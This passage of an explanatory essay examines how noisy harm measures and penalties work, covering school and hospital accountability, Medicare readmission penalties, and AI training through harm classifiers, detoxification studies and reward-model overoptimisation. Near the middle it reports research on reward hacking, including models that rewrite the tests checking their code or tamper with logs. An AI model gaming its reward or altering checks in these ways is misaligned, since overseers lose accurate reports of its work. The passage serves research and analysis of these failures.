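Noise can prevent the regulator from telling which clinics are good without weakening the clinics' incentive to improve. If the regulator charges the same amount for each recorded harm, the expected fine depends only on the expected number of harms, because the recording errors average out to zero. At $100 per harm, preventing ten harms still saves the clinic $1,000 on average. A *risk-neutral* clinic, one that cares only about its average cost, therefore keeps its full incentive however noisy the record is.

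Clinics and employees may also dislike risk. Mehta (2019), in *Measuring quality for use in incentive schemes*, applies the standard model of this to teachers. An employer pays the teacher a share β of measured output, and the teacher's effort is β/γ, where γ reflects how quickly extra effort becomes costly. Noise does not appear in that expression. It matters because a teacher who dislikes uncertain pay has to be offered more to take the job, so the employer does best with a smaller share,

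β = 1 / (1 + ξγσ²)

where ξ is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of everything in the score that the teacher can't control. If ξγ is 0.5, the best share falls from 1 without noise to one half at a variance of 2 and one third at a variance of 4. Noise weakens the incentive here only because the employer responds to it by choosing a gentler scheme. A regulator that doesn't have to compensate clinics for risk has less reason to do so, although a small clinic may be unable to survive an unlucky year.

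When a penalty depends on a threshold, noise directly changes how much a clinic saves by preventing harms. Under the $10,000 fine for exceeding 5 percent, a clinic with 1,000 cases and a true rate of 6 percent has about a 10 percent chance of escaping the fine by luck. Preventing five harms raises that chance to 27 percent, which saves the clinic about $1,700 on average, compared with only $500 under a charge of $100 per harm. But a clinic with a true rate of 10 percent has practically no chance of escaping the fine, so preventing five harms saves it less than a cent on average.

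Under a threshold, a clinic's incentive is roughly the fine, times the effect of quality on the harm rate, times the height of the clinic's score distribution at the threshold. Noise makes this distribution lower and wider, which weakens the incentive for clinics near the threshold and gives some incentive to clinics further away. If the noise is normally distributed, a clinic's incentive is strongest when the standard deviation of the noise equals the distance between the clinic's true harm rate and the threshold.

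### A fine for any recorded harm

For rare and serious harms, a regulator may set the threshold at zero and impose a single fine of F on an operator that records any harm during the year. Suppose a product causes harm in 1 of 10,000 uses, and quality work would halve that rate. With n uses and a harm rate of p, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares this fine with a charge of F for every harm.

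| Uses per year | Chance of a fine before the work | Chance after it | Fall in the expected fine | Fall under a charge per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.005F | 0.005F |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.046F | 0.05F |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 39.3% | 0.24F | 0.5F |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.007F | 5F |

The smallest and largest operators have almost no financial incentive to halve their harm rates, because the smallest will almost certainly escape the fine either way and the largest will almost certainly pay it. Halving the rate is worth most to an operator with about 13,900 uses, but saves it only a quarter of the fine on average.

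The small operator's problem is partly scale. In the first row, the two kinds of fine give the same saving, so the small operator has as much reason per use to do quality work that costs a little each time, such as an extra inspection, as it would under a charge per harm. But a redesign that costs $600 however many people use the product would be justified only if the fine exceeded about $120,000, and a business with 100 uses a year may not have that much to lose.

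For the large operator, the zero threshold itself removes almost all the incentive to start improving. It expects ten harms a year, and even an expected five would make a fine nearly certain. Halving the harm rate once saves an expected 0.7 percent of the fine, a second halving saves 7.5 percent and a third saves 20 percent. An operator that can manage only one halving has almost no reason to attempt it, although it would prevent more harm than the next two combined.

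### Large and small schools

The best-known evidence on noise and organisation size comes from American schools. Many US states pay or sanction schools according to test scores. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002) draws mainly on data from North Carolina, where Kane and Staiger could follow pupils from one grade to the next.

The noise was estimated by checking how far each year's change in scores reversed the next year. If scores move only by luck, an unusually good year raises one annual change and lowers the next, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. If every change lasts, the correlation is zero. Doubling the correlation and dropping the minus sign therefore gives the share of the variance in annual changes that is temporary. For fourth-grade mathematics, the correlation was −0.37, so 74 percent of the variance was temporary.

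Some states use pupils' average progress over a year because it favours schools in rich districts less than raw scores do, but it is also noisier. Temporary factors made up 56 percent of the variance in this measure among the smallest fifth of schools and 34 percent among the largest fifth, so the reliability weights were 0.44 and 0.66.

In 1997, North Carolina began honouring the 25 schools with the highest average progress. Over four years, 27.7 percent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2 percent of the largest tenth. Average progress did not differ significantly between the two groups. Small schools were also more likely to rank at the bottom. All but one of the elementary schools that received state assistance teams because of poor results were among the smallest 40 percent.

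Suppose a small and a large school have the same expected score, but luck moves the small school's score by a standard deviation of 2 points and the large school's by 1 point. If an award requires 4 points above their current expected score, a real improvement of one point raises the small school's chance of winning from 2.3 to 6.7 percent and the large school's from 0.003 to 0.13 percent. If the award requires only their current expected score, the large school has the stronger incentive, because the same improvement raises its chance from 50 to 84 percent and the small school's from 50 to 69 percent.

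Kane and Staiger conclude that large schools are "likely to be unmotivated" by programmes that reward or punish the extremes. They infer this effect on effort from data on which schools won awards. Teachers needn't know any statistics to lose motivation, because Kane and Staiger expect them to learn from experience, for instance when their best efforts fail one year and less work succeeds the next. One remedy is to give awards to the top 5 percent of schools within each size class. Another is to set the threshold nearer the middle, as North Carolina did when it gave most of its award money to the roughly two thirds of schools that it rated "exemplary" in 1999.

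Rules that punish any single failure have the same weakness as a fine for any recorded harm. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, the US school law of 2001, required schools to improve in reading and mathematics every year. In North Carolina, the share of pupils proficient in mathematics rose from 55 to 70 percent over five years, yet Kane and Staiger found that over 98 percent of the state's elementary schools would have failed this requirement at least once. California required each sizeable racial, ethnic or low-income group in a school to improve before the school could win an award, so each additional group gave the school another chance to miss out through bad luck. Among the smallest fifth of schools, 82 percent of those with one such group won, against 47 percent of those with four or more, even though the schools with more groups had improved slightly more on average.

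### How many cases a rare harm needs

A regulator could wait for the noise to average out, but with rare harms the wait is very long. Suppose it wants to tell an operator with a harm rate of p from one with a rate of p/2. It accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference between two equally safe operators, and it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The standard approximation for the number of cases it needs from each is

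n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + (p/2)(1 − p/2)] / (p/2)²

When p is small, this is about 47/p, so the worse operator has to cause about 47 harms before the comparison is reliable.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Cases needed from each operator | Time needed at 1,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 5 months |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 | 47 years |
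| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 470 years |

An operator that lowers its harm rate may still be unable to show it with a clean record. About 30,000 uses without a harm would be enough to reject a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, but an operator that has halved its rate to 1 in 20,000 has only a 22 percent chance of getting through that many uses without a harm. With fewer uses, a clean record is very weak evidence of a low rate. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) makes this point about new surgical programmes that had recorded no deaths, and calls the result unsurprising when the expected death rate is 2.19 percent. At that rate, a programme with 50 operations has a one in three chance of recording no deaths.

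Even when a harm is fairly common, a typical hospital can have too few patients for a regulator to tell its harm rate from another hospital's. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, studied 377,615 heart-attack cases among Medicare patients at 4,289 US hospitals over two and a half years. About 15 percent of the patients died within 30 days. By the formula above, a regulator needs about 275 patients from each of two hospitals to tell a death rate of 15 percent from one of 7.5 percent, but the median hospital had 79.

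The clinic has the same difficulty in judging its own work. Under a charge per harm, noise doesn't reduce the expected saving from better care, but the clinic can't see that saving in a few years of its own records. It needs other evidence, such as clinical trials, to learn that better care prevents harm.

### The trouble with correcting for luck

Since waiting is impractical, statisticians usually correct noisy scores by *shrinkage*. They replace each clinic's measured rate m with the estimate A + w(m − A), where A is the average rate and w is smaller when the clinic's data are less reliable. A smaller w pulls the estimate closer to the average. This is the right way to estimate how safe each clinic is, and it spares many clinics an undeserved bad reputation.

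The same correction weakens the incentive when it is used to set a fine. When a clinic improves, its shrunken rate falls by only w times as much as its measured rate. If w is 0.2, the clinic's incentive is as weak as if it had recorded only a fifth of its harms, even though it hid none.

The weight also depends on how much clinics differ. If all clinics were equally dangerous, Var(h) would be zero, every shrunken rate would equal the average, and no clinic could lower its fine by becoming safer on its own. A penalty that brought all clinics to the same standard would therefore remove its own incentive.

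Medicare moves a hospital's readmission figure closer to the expected number before calculating its penalty. In an example from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, a hospital has 24 readmissions where the formula expects 20, but is penalized as if it had 22, which halves its excess (*Problems with the computation of HRRP penalties*, 2018). The adjustment is stronger for smaller hospitals. According to MedPAC, hospitals with few cases "do not have much incentive to invest in reducing readmissions" because of how Medicare computes their rates (*Refining the hospital readmissions reduction program*, 2013).

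Shrinkage can also pull a score towards the wrong average. Hospital Compare, Medicare's public comparison site, shrank heart-attack death rates towards a single national average, so small hospitals looked about as safe as the rest. George and colleagues call this "a mistake" because small hospitals as a group clearly had higher death rates than the national average, even though any one of them had too few patients to show that its estimate was wrong. George and colleagues propose shrinking each hospital's rate towards that of hospitals with similar volumes and facilities. The error may matter less for other treatments, such as heart-bypass surgery, where *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* describes the link between volume and mortality as relatively weak. Shrinking towards a better average would make the published estimates more accurate, but a small hospital's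 score would still reflect only a fraction w of its own improvement.

Shrinkage involves a trade-off between wrongly labelling average hospitals and missing low-quality ones. The trade magazine OR Manager (2016) reports a study of hospitals with few cases, in which shrinkage missed 90.6 percent of the low-quality hospitals, compared with 65.3 percent without it. But only 5.3 percent of the hospitals labelled low-quality with shrinkage were really average, compared with 38.9 percent without it. The researchers preferred shrinkage if wrongly labelling an average hospital is the worse mistake. But if the label brings a fine, a low-quality hospital pays it less than 10 percent of the time under shrinkage, so becoming average saves it at most a tenth of the fine on average. Without shrinkage, it could save up to about a third.

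Mehta shows that if every clinic has the same number of cases, the regulator can restore the original incentive by dividing the rate of payment by the weight w. If w is 0.2, the regulator has to charge five times as much per harm. This also restores the original risk, because a fivefold charge on the shrunken rate is the same as the original charge on the recorded rate, apart from a fixed sum.

When clinics differ in size, a single multiplier can't give them all the proper incentive. If a small clinic has a weight of 0.2 and a large one has 0.8, doubling the fine gives the small clinic 40 percent of the proper incentive and the large one 160 percent. A separate multiplier for each clinic would work, but the regulator would then be charging for raw harms again.

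For teachers, Mehta finds that whether raw or shrunken scores work better depends on how class size relates to quality. In Los Angeles, the best and worst teachers had the smallest classes, so shrinkage pulled toward the average the scores that an administrator most wanted to tell apart. In a simulation based on these data, shrunken scores led to 9 percent more classification errors than raw scores did in identifying the worst 1 percent of reading teachers. In the model where pay affects effort, switching to raw scores raised output by 2 percent. The opposite pattern of class sizes would favour shrinkage.

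Kane and Staiger, by contrast, propose a scheme that sorts schools by size, averages scores over several years, and pays small schools less for beating expectations because their scores are less reliable. This is reasonable if random variation in pay makes teachers worse off. But the reliability weight is a poor guide to how much smaller the payments should be, because it reflects how much schools differ, not how much risk their teachers can bear.

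They also observe that test scores serve two purposes, providing incentives and identifying good practice, and that only the second really requires a precise measure. The same division could work for harm rates. A regulator can use shrunken rates to decide which clinics to recommend or inspect, and still charge each clinic for the harms it records.

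## What happens when the measured rate is pushed close to zero?

Correcting a clinic's score for luck assumes that the measured and true harm rates are related in the same way at every level. A penalty that works makes this assumption less reliable, because it moves clinics and AI models towards rates that were rare when the regulator or developer chose the measure. The regulator or developer then has to extrapolate from its earlier data rather than interpolate within it, a change that *Embedded Agency* links to extremal Goodhart.

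Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In *model insufficiency*, a single relation between measure and goal holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned too simple a version of it:

M = G(s) + G′(s)

Here s is the state of the system, G is the goal, and G′ is the error that the simplification adds (not a slope). The error is small where the regulator gathered its data but can be large elsewhere. Suppose the quality of an answer L hundred words long is 10L − L². A developer who has seen only answers of up to 200 words fits the straight line 8L + 0.67, which stays within 0.67 points of the true quality in that range. For a 1,000-word answer, the line predicts a quality of about 81, but the true value is zero.

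In a *change of regime*, the relation itself is different beyond some point a. Manheim and Garrabrant set the goal at M + x up to a and at M + y above it. They give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The extreme of a harm rate is at the low end, so the formula becomes

h = m + x when m is at least a, and
h = m + y when m is below a.

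Suppose clinics that record harm in at least 1 percent of cases miss it in another 2 percent. Suppose also that clinics that record less than 1 percent have mostly stopped filling in the forms and miss harm in another 4 percent. A clinic whose measured rate falls from 1.5 to 0.5 percent then appears three times as safe, but its true rate has risen from 3.5 to 4.5 percent.

A better analysis of the ordinary data might correct the line for answer length, since the curve is already slightly visible in answers under 200 words. But no analysis of clinics with measured rates above 1 percent could show what happens at lower rates.

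### A classifier with little harm left to find

Both forms can affect an automatic harm check. Consider a classifier that flags 90 percent of an AI model's harmful outputs and 1 percent of its harmless ones. The measured harm rate is

m = 0.9h + 0.01(1 − h) = 0.01 + 0.89h

The table shows what the classifier flags among 10,000 outputs as the true harm rate falls.

| True harm rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Fall in flags if real harm halves | Fall in flags if false flags halve |
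|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 45% | 5% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.4% | 50% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. A developer might check its flags when the true harm rate is 10 percent and find that nine in ten are right. If the developer still trusts the flags when the rate is 0.1 percent, most of them will be wrong. This is model insufficiency, because treating every flag as harm works well enough only when harm is common.

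The incentive to prevent real harm remains. Under a fixed charge per flag, replacing a harmful output with an ordinary harmless one saves 0.89 of a charge on average in every row. However, at a true rate of 0.1 percent there are eleven false flags for each correct one, so the developer can lower the measured rate much further by steering the model away from harmless content that looks bad than by preventing real harm. In reinforcement learning, this can happen without anyone choosing it. If each flag subtracts reward, 92 percent of the penalties fall on harmless outputs and push the model away from them.

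This classifier would flag 1 percent of outputs even if the model produced nothing harmful, so a developer who must get the measured rate below 0.5 percent can do so only by avoiding content that triggers false flags.

As the measured rate approaches zero, most of the remaining harm can be harm that the classifier misses. Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs in 10,000, and the classifier catches 900 of them. If training replaces everything the classifier flags with harmless text that it does not flag, the measured rate falls to zero, but the model still produces the 100 harmful outputs that the classifier missed. The share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches has then fallen from 90 percent to zero.

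### The detoxification experiments of 2021

Researchers saw much of this in early work on toxic language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried three ways of making it less toxic: removing toxic documents from the training data, discarding toxic outputs and drawing new ones, and using a method called PPLM to steer the model away from toxic text as it wrote. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier, trained on online comments, that estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

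The model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and the researchers counted how often at least one scored above 0.5. With all three methods combined, this rate fell from 87 to 8 percent for toxic prompts, from 44 to 1 percent for non-toxic prompts, and from 16 percent to almost zero with no prompt.

Pushing down the measured rate did improve the outputs. Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic, and their average ratings fell largely in step with the automatic scores. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, even though such a score should mean at least a 75 percent chance of toxicity. Harmless mentions of identity groups often caused these false positives. With the strictest filter on the training data, 30 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for the benchmark's prompts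 contained the word "gay".

Welbl and colleagues doubted that lower toxicity scores would further reduce toxicity as people judge it. Their raters worked on samples that over-represented high scores, so the finding applies to flagged outputs rather than typical ones. However, a developer who keeps penalising flags is acting on those same flagged outputs.

The strictest filter, which kept only 22 percent of the training documents, lowered the model's score but also made it worse at predicting text. The model did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of word prediction, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Raters saw little change in grammar or coherence, so someone reading a few samples could have missed the decline.

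Filtering hurt predictions about some groups more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, but afterwards it did worse on text about the women. Of the ethnic groups tested, the model had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering hurt those predictions most.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern in *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Detoxification with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap, and at the extreme, perplexity on African-American English was more than 400 times that on White-aligned English.

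The measured rate could also make one set of outputs look worse than another when their true rates were similar. Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English. The classifier flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22 percent of the African-American English prompts and 14 percent of the White-aligned ones. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity in the continuations of both.

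Adding a second measure, such as average prediction loss, may not expose the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of outputs, it can raise the average loss on a document of n tokens (words or parts of words) by at most ln(1/ε)/n per token. For a filter that accepts a quarter of outputs and a document of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014, compared with a typical loss of about 2.4. A filter could therefore block every text about female actors and barely affect the average loss.

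These models only continued text, and they were far smaller than the assistants of 2026. Newer classifiers may no longer wrongly flag text for containing the word "gay", but most of their flags will still be false if harmful text becomes rare enough relative to their error rate on harmless text.

### When every model passes the test

The same arithmetic limits what a safety test can show once most models score close to 100 percent. Suppose a developer runs two models through the classifier above. Model A produces harm in 0.1 percent of outputs but avoids many harmless subjects, so the classifier wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of its harmless outputs. Model B produces half as much harm but avoids fewer subjects, and the classifier wrongly flags the usual 1 percent of its harmless outputs. The measured rates are 0.59 percent for A and 1.04 percent for B. These convert to harmlessness scores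 of 99.4 and 99.0, so the test ranks A first even though it produces twice as much harm.

Even if both models wrote equally freely, a perfect check would need about 47,000 outputs from each to tell a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent, by the approximation used earlier for clinics. This classifier would need about 840,000 from each, because its false flags add noise without adding to the difference. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the expected numbers of flags are 10.9 and 10.4, and chance alone moves each by about 3.

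Longer tests of the same kind are therefore an expensive remedy. A developer could instead look for prompts that still often provoke harm, so that real harm again makes up a large share of the flags, or have people check the flagged outputs. Welbl and colleagues recommend measures that better match what people perceive as toxic, with separate test sets for different kinds of toxicity. Separate test sets would at least show whether a model with a near-perfect average still produces a particular kind of harm.

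### A better score for a worse model

Besides wasting effort and harming things the score leaves out, pushing the score too far can undo the improvement in the quality it stands for. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Each has a true probability q of being acceptable and a value s for a spurious feature that the reward model has mistakenly learned to reward. The reward is r = 0.6q + 0.4s.

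| Output | Probability before training | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks like an excellent proxy for acceptability. Their correlation is 0.88, because the output that breaks the pattern is rare. Training then multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

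| λ | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones, and average reward and acceptability both rise. Once the mediocre outputs are nearly gone, the only way to raise the reward is to replace good outputs with the hack. Acceptability peaks at about 0.862 and falls below its starting value once λ is under about 0.008. Between the peak and the end, acceptability falls by 0.462 while the average reward rises by only 0.021, so a developer watching the reward would still see slow, steady progress.

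Gans chose the numbers to illustrate the point. If s were 0.9 for the hack, its reward would be 0.60, and hard optimisation would settle on the good output. The outcome depends on whether any available output scores higher than the best one for a bad reason. A large language model has too many possible outputs for the developer to check them all in advance.

### Overoptimisation curves

Trained reward models show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured it in 2022 in an artificial setting. Paying people to score enough answers would have been expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

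They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the original model by the *KL divergence*, the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P is the probability of an output under the new model and Q its probability under the original. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to

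R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the slope of each formula to zero shows how much room there is for error. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning it is gone at e, or about 2.7, times the best distance. (The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails when d is very small, where it implies an infinite slope.)

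Noise alone could not produce this fall. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, at a rate equal to the reliability weight. The paper therefore attributes the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal Goodhart, in which training moves the answers away from those used to train the proxy.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Optimising a larger language model brought a smaller gain, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times during optimisation should add βd log k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. This would reduce the extremal error but not the regressional error.

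A penalty on KL divergence slowed training, much as stopping early would, but did not produce a higher gold score at any given KL distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the curves leave out any gap between its labels and what people want. They also leave out adversarial Goodhart, because the researchers judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. That exclusion had become important by 2026. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same drift into regions that were rare in the evaluator's training data, but also covers models that rewrite the tests meant to check their code or tamper with logs. It also includes programmatic checks, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The 2022 formulas may still describe how a model drifts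 into regions where a reward model is unreliable, but they give little reason to expect a smooth, predictable decline when a model can alter the test itself.

### Why rare, large errors matter

Several mathematical results explain when optimisation levels off, when it backfires and when it is safe. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of G.

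Whether the weak or strong form of Goodhart's law holds depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare. When the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers goes to zero, but very slowly. When the goal is bounded and the errors are exponentially distributed, the weak form holds. The expected goal rises with the score and then levels off, after which a higher score gives no further information about the goal.

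Errors that follow a power law, where the chance of an error near x shrinks like x to the power −β, can give the *strong* law, a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. Suppose β is 3.5 and an option needs a score of at least 10 to be selected. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and one with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Under a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the more its score exceeds 10 on average. The average excess is (10 − G)/(β − 2), where G is the true value, so it is 6 points for the better option and about 6.7 for the worse one. Among the selected options, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

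If the errors are independent and the goal is bounded, the expected value of the goal rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection. The regulator loses the gains from moderate selection but does no worse than choosing at random. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, however, extreme scores are strong evidence of extreme quality.

The paper also gives a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors: the selected fraction of options should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the regulator can narrow the options to roughly the top half, and with 0.99, to the top 14 percent. Narrowing them safely to the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, the regulator can select much smaller fractions. At a correlation of 0.99, the measure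 then remains useful until the selected fraction falls below about 2 in 100 billion.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a careless clinic may well have both worse care and worse records. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it in two cases. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is greater than b, the expected goal among options that score above a high threshold t is about

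t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, this is 0.8t when the two are unrelated, 0.71t when c is 1, and t when c is −1. The correlation among the top scorers still goes to zero, but the goal keeps improving, an outcome Majka and El-Mhamdi call *benign*. So a vanishing correlation is not in itself a reason to stop optimising.

The paper's other case is much worse because bad options produce larger errors, so a very high score is a sign of low quality. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With an average goal of 1 and an error of at least 1, the expected goal above a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001 when the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 0.000001 when it is 1/x³. This is one constructed example, not a general law, but it shows that checking the tail of the error is not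 enough if the error depends on quality.

(They also define the terms differently. For them, the strong law means that the goal goes to its minimum, so a goal that merely falls back to its average counts as weak.)

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to the KL penalty in AI training. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The paper proves that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and not from real quality, the second model may be no better than the original.

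A model can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing an enormous reward. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², so it exceeds 1,000 once in a million outputs. Raising that to once in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.08. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the chance of exceeding x were e to the power −x, both changes would require a KL divergence of about 10, so the penalty would discourage them. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's expected quality grow without bound.

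Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's rewards for random strings. The larger model's rewards for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but using the best one in 1 percent of outputs would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, despite a KL divergence of more than 13. They conclude that these models are consistent with light tails, but they expect that the errors are not independent of quality and warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

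They also note that a bounded reward rules out this particular failure. A measured harm rate can't fall below zero, and neither can a fine proportional to it, so both are bounded. But the rewards in Gans's example all lie between 0 and 1, and training still ended on the worst output because that output had the largest error. For a penalty on harm, it therefore matters more whether some of the cases with the lowest measured harm score well only because their harm was measured wrongly.

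## What have harm-rate penalties done in hospitals, workplaces and factories?

The clinics in the earlier examples were hypothetical, so we could simply state their true harm rates. Researchers studying a real penalty have to measure changes in quality without relying on the record that determines the penalty. They can use an outcome that is hard to misreport, such as deaths, or send their own inspectors. They also need a comparison group, because harm often falls for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

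### Readmissions to American hospitals

Medicare counts a readmission when a patient returns to any hospital as an inpatient within 30 days of discharge. Some patients return because the first hospital treated them badly or sent them home too soon, so the readmission rate is a proxy for the quality of care. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, and since 2012 Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose rates are too high. The programme began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added other conditions.

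For each condition, Medicare estimates the hospital's readmissions (with the shrinkage described earlier) and divides them by the number an average hospital would have with the same patients. The result is the *excess readmission ratio*, r. A ratio of 1.1 means 10 percent more readmissions than expected. Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, writes out the formula for the payment cut, which amounts to

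cut = sum over conditions of max(0, r − 1) × b / B

where b is what Medicare paid the hospital for patients with that condition over three years, and B is what it paid for all inpatients. The law now limits the cut to 3 percent. As KFF's *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns* explains, Medicare applies it to payments for all admissions, not just those for the listed conditions.

Suppose Medicare pays a hospital $100 million a year, including $2 million for 200 heart-failure patients. An average hospital would readmit 40 of them, but this hospital's adjusted figure is 44, a ratio of 1.1. Medicare therefore cuts its payments by 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.2 percent, or $200,000. That is $50,000 for each excess readmission, five times the $10,000 Medicare pays for a stay, because the expected readmission rate is one in five. If hospitals generally reduced the rate to one in ten, the penalty for each excess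 readmission would be ten times the payment for a stay. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Does Not Provide the Right Incentives* lists a multiplier and the cap among the features that distinguish the programme from similar schemes that work well in theory.

This hospital saves money by bringing its adjusted figure down from 44 to 40 but saves nothing by going lower, because Medicare pays no bonus for a ratio under 1. It also can't use a good record on pneumonia to offset a bad one on heart failure. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, count 2,241 penalised hospitals among the 3,128 that Medicare assessed in the first round, including 331 at the cap, which was then 1 percent. By the third year, when the cap was 3 percent, fewer than 5 percent of hospitals reached it, according to Gupta. The flat part of the schedule below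 the average therefore matters more than the flat part at the cap.

Hospitals seem to have responded roughly as this schedule would suggest. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* reports that between 2016 and 2019, excess readmissions fell most at the hospitals with the most money at stake and rose by 4 to 7 percent at hospitals that began with no incentive. About a third of the link between the size of the incentive and the change in readmissions was regression to the mean, because some of the worst hospitals had just been unlucky. The excess readmission ratio also compares each hospital with the average, so when the penalised hospitals improve, the others' ratios go up even if their care stays the same. This makes the contrast between the two groups look larger than it was.

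*Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no such pattern. Readmissions fell no faster at hospitals where Medicare patients filled more of the beds. This may be a weak test because, as Gupta points out, total Medicare revenue appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the penalty and nearly cancels out. What a hospital owes therefore depends mainly on the excess ratio and the revenue from each condition.

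### Better care or fewer admissions?

A hospital can lower its readmission rate without improving its care, because its doctors often decide whether to admit a patient who comes back. If they treat the patient in the emergency department and send them home, Medicare doesn't count the visit as a readmission.

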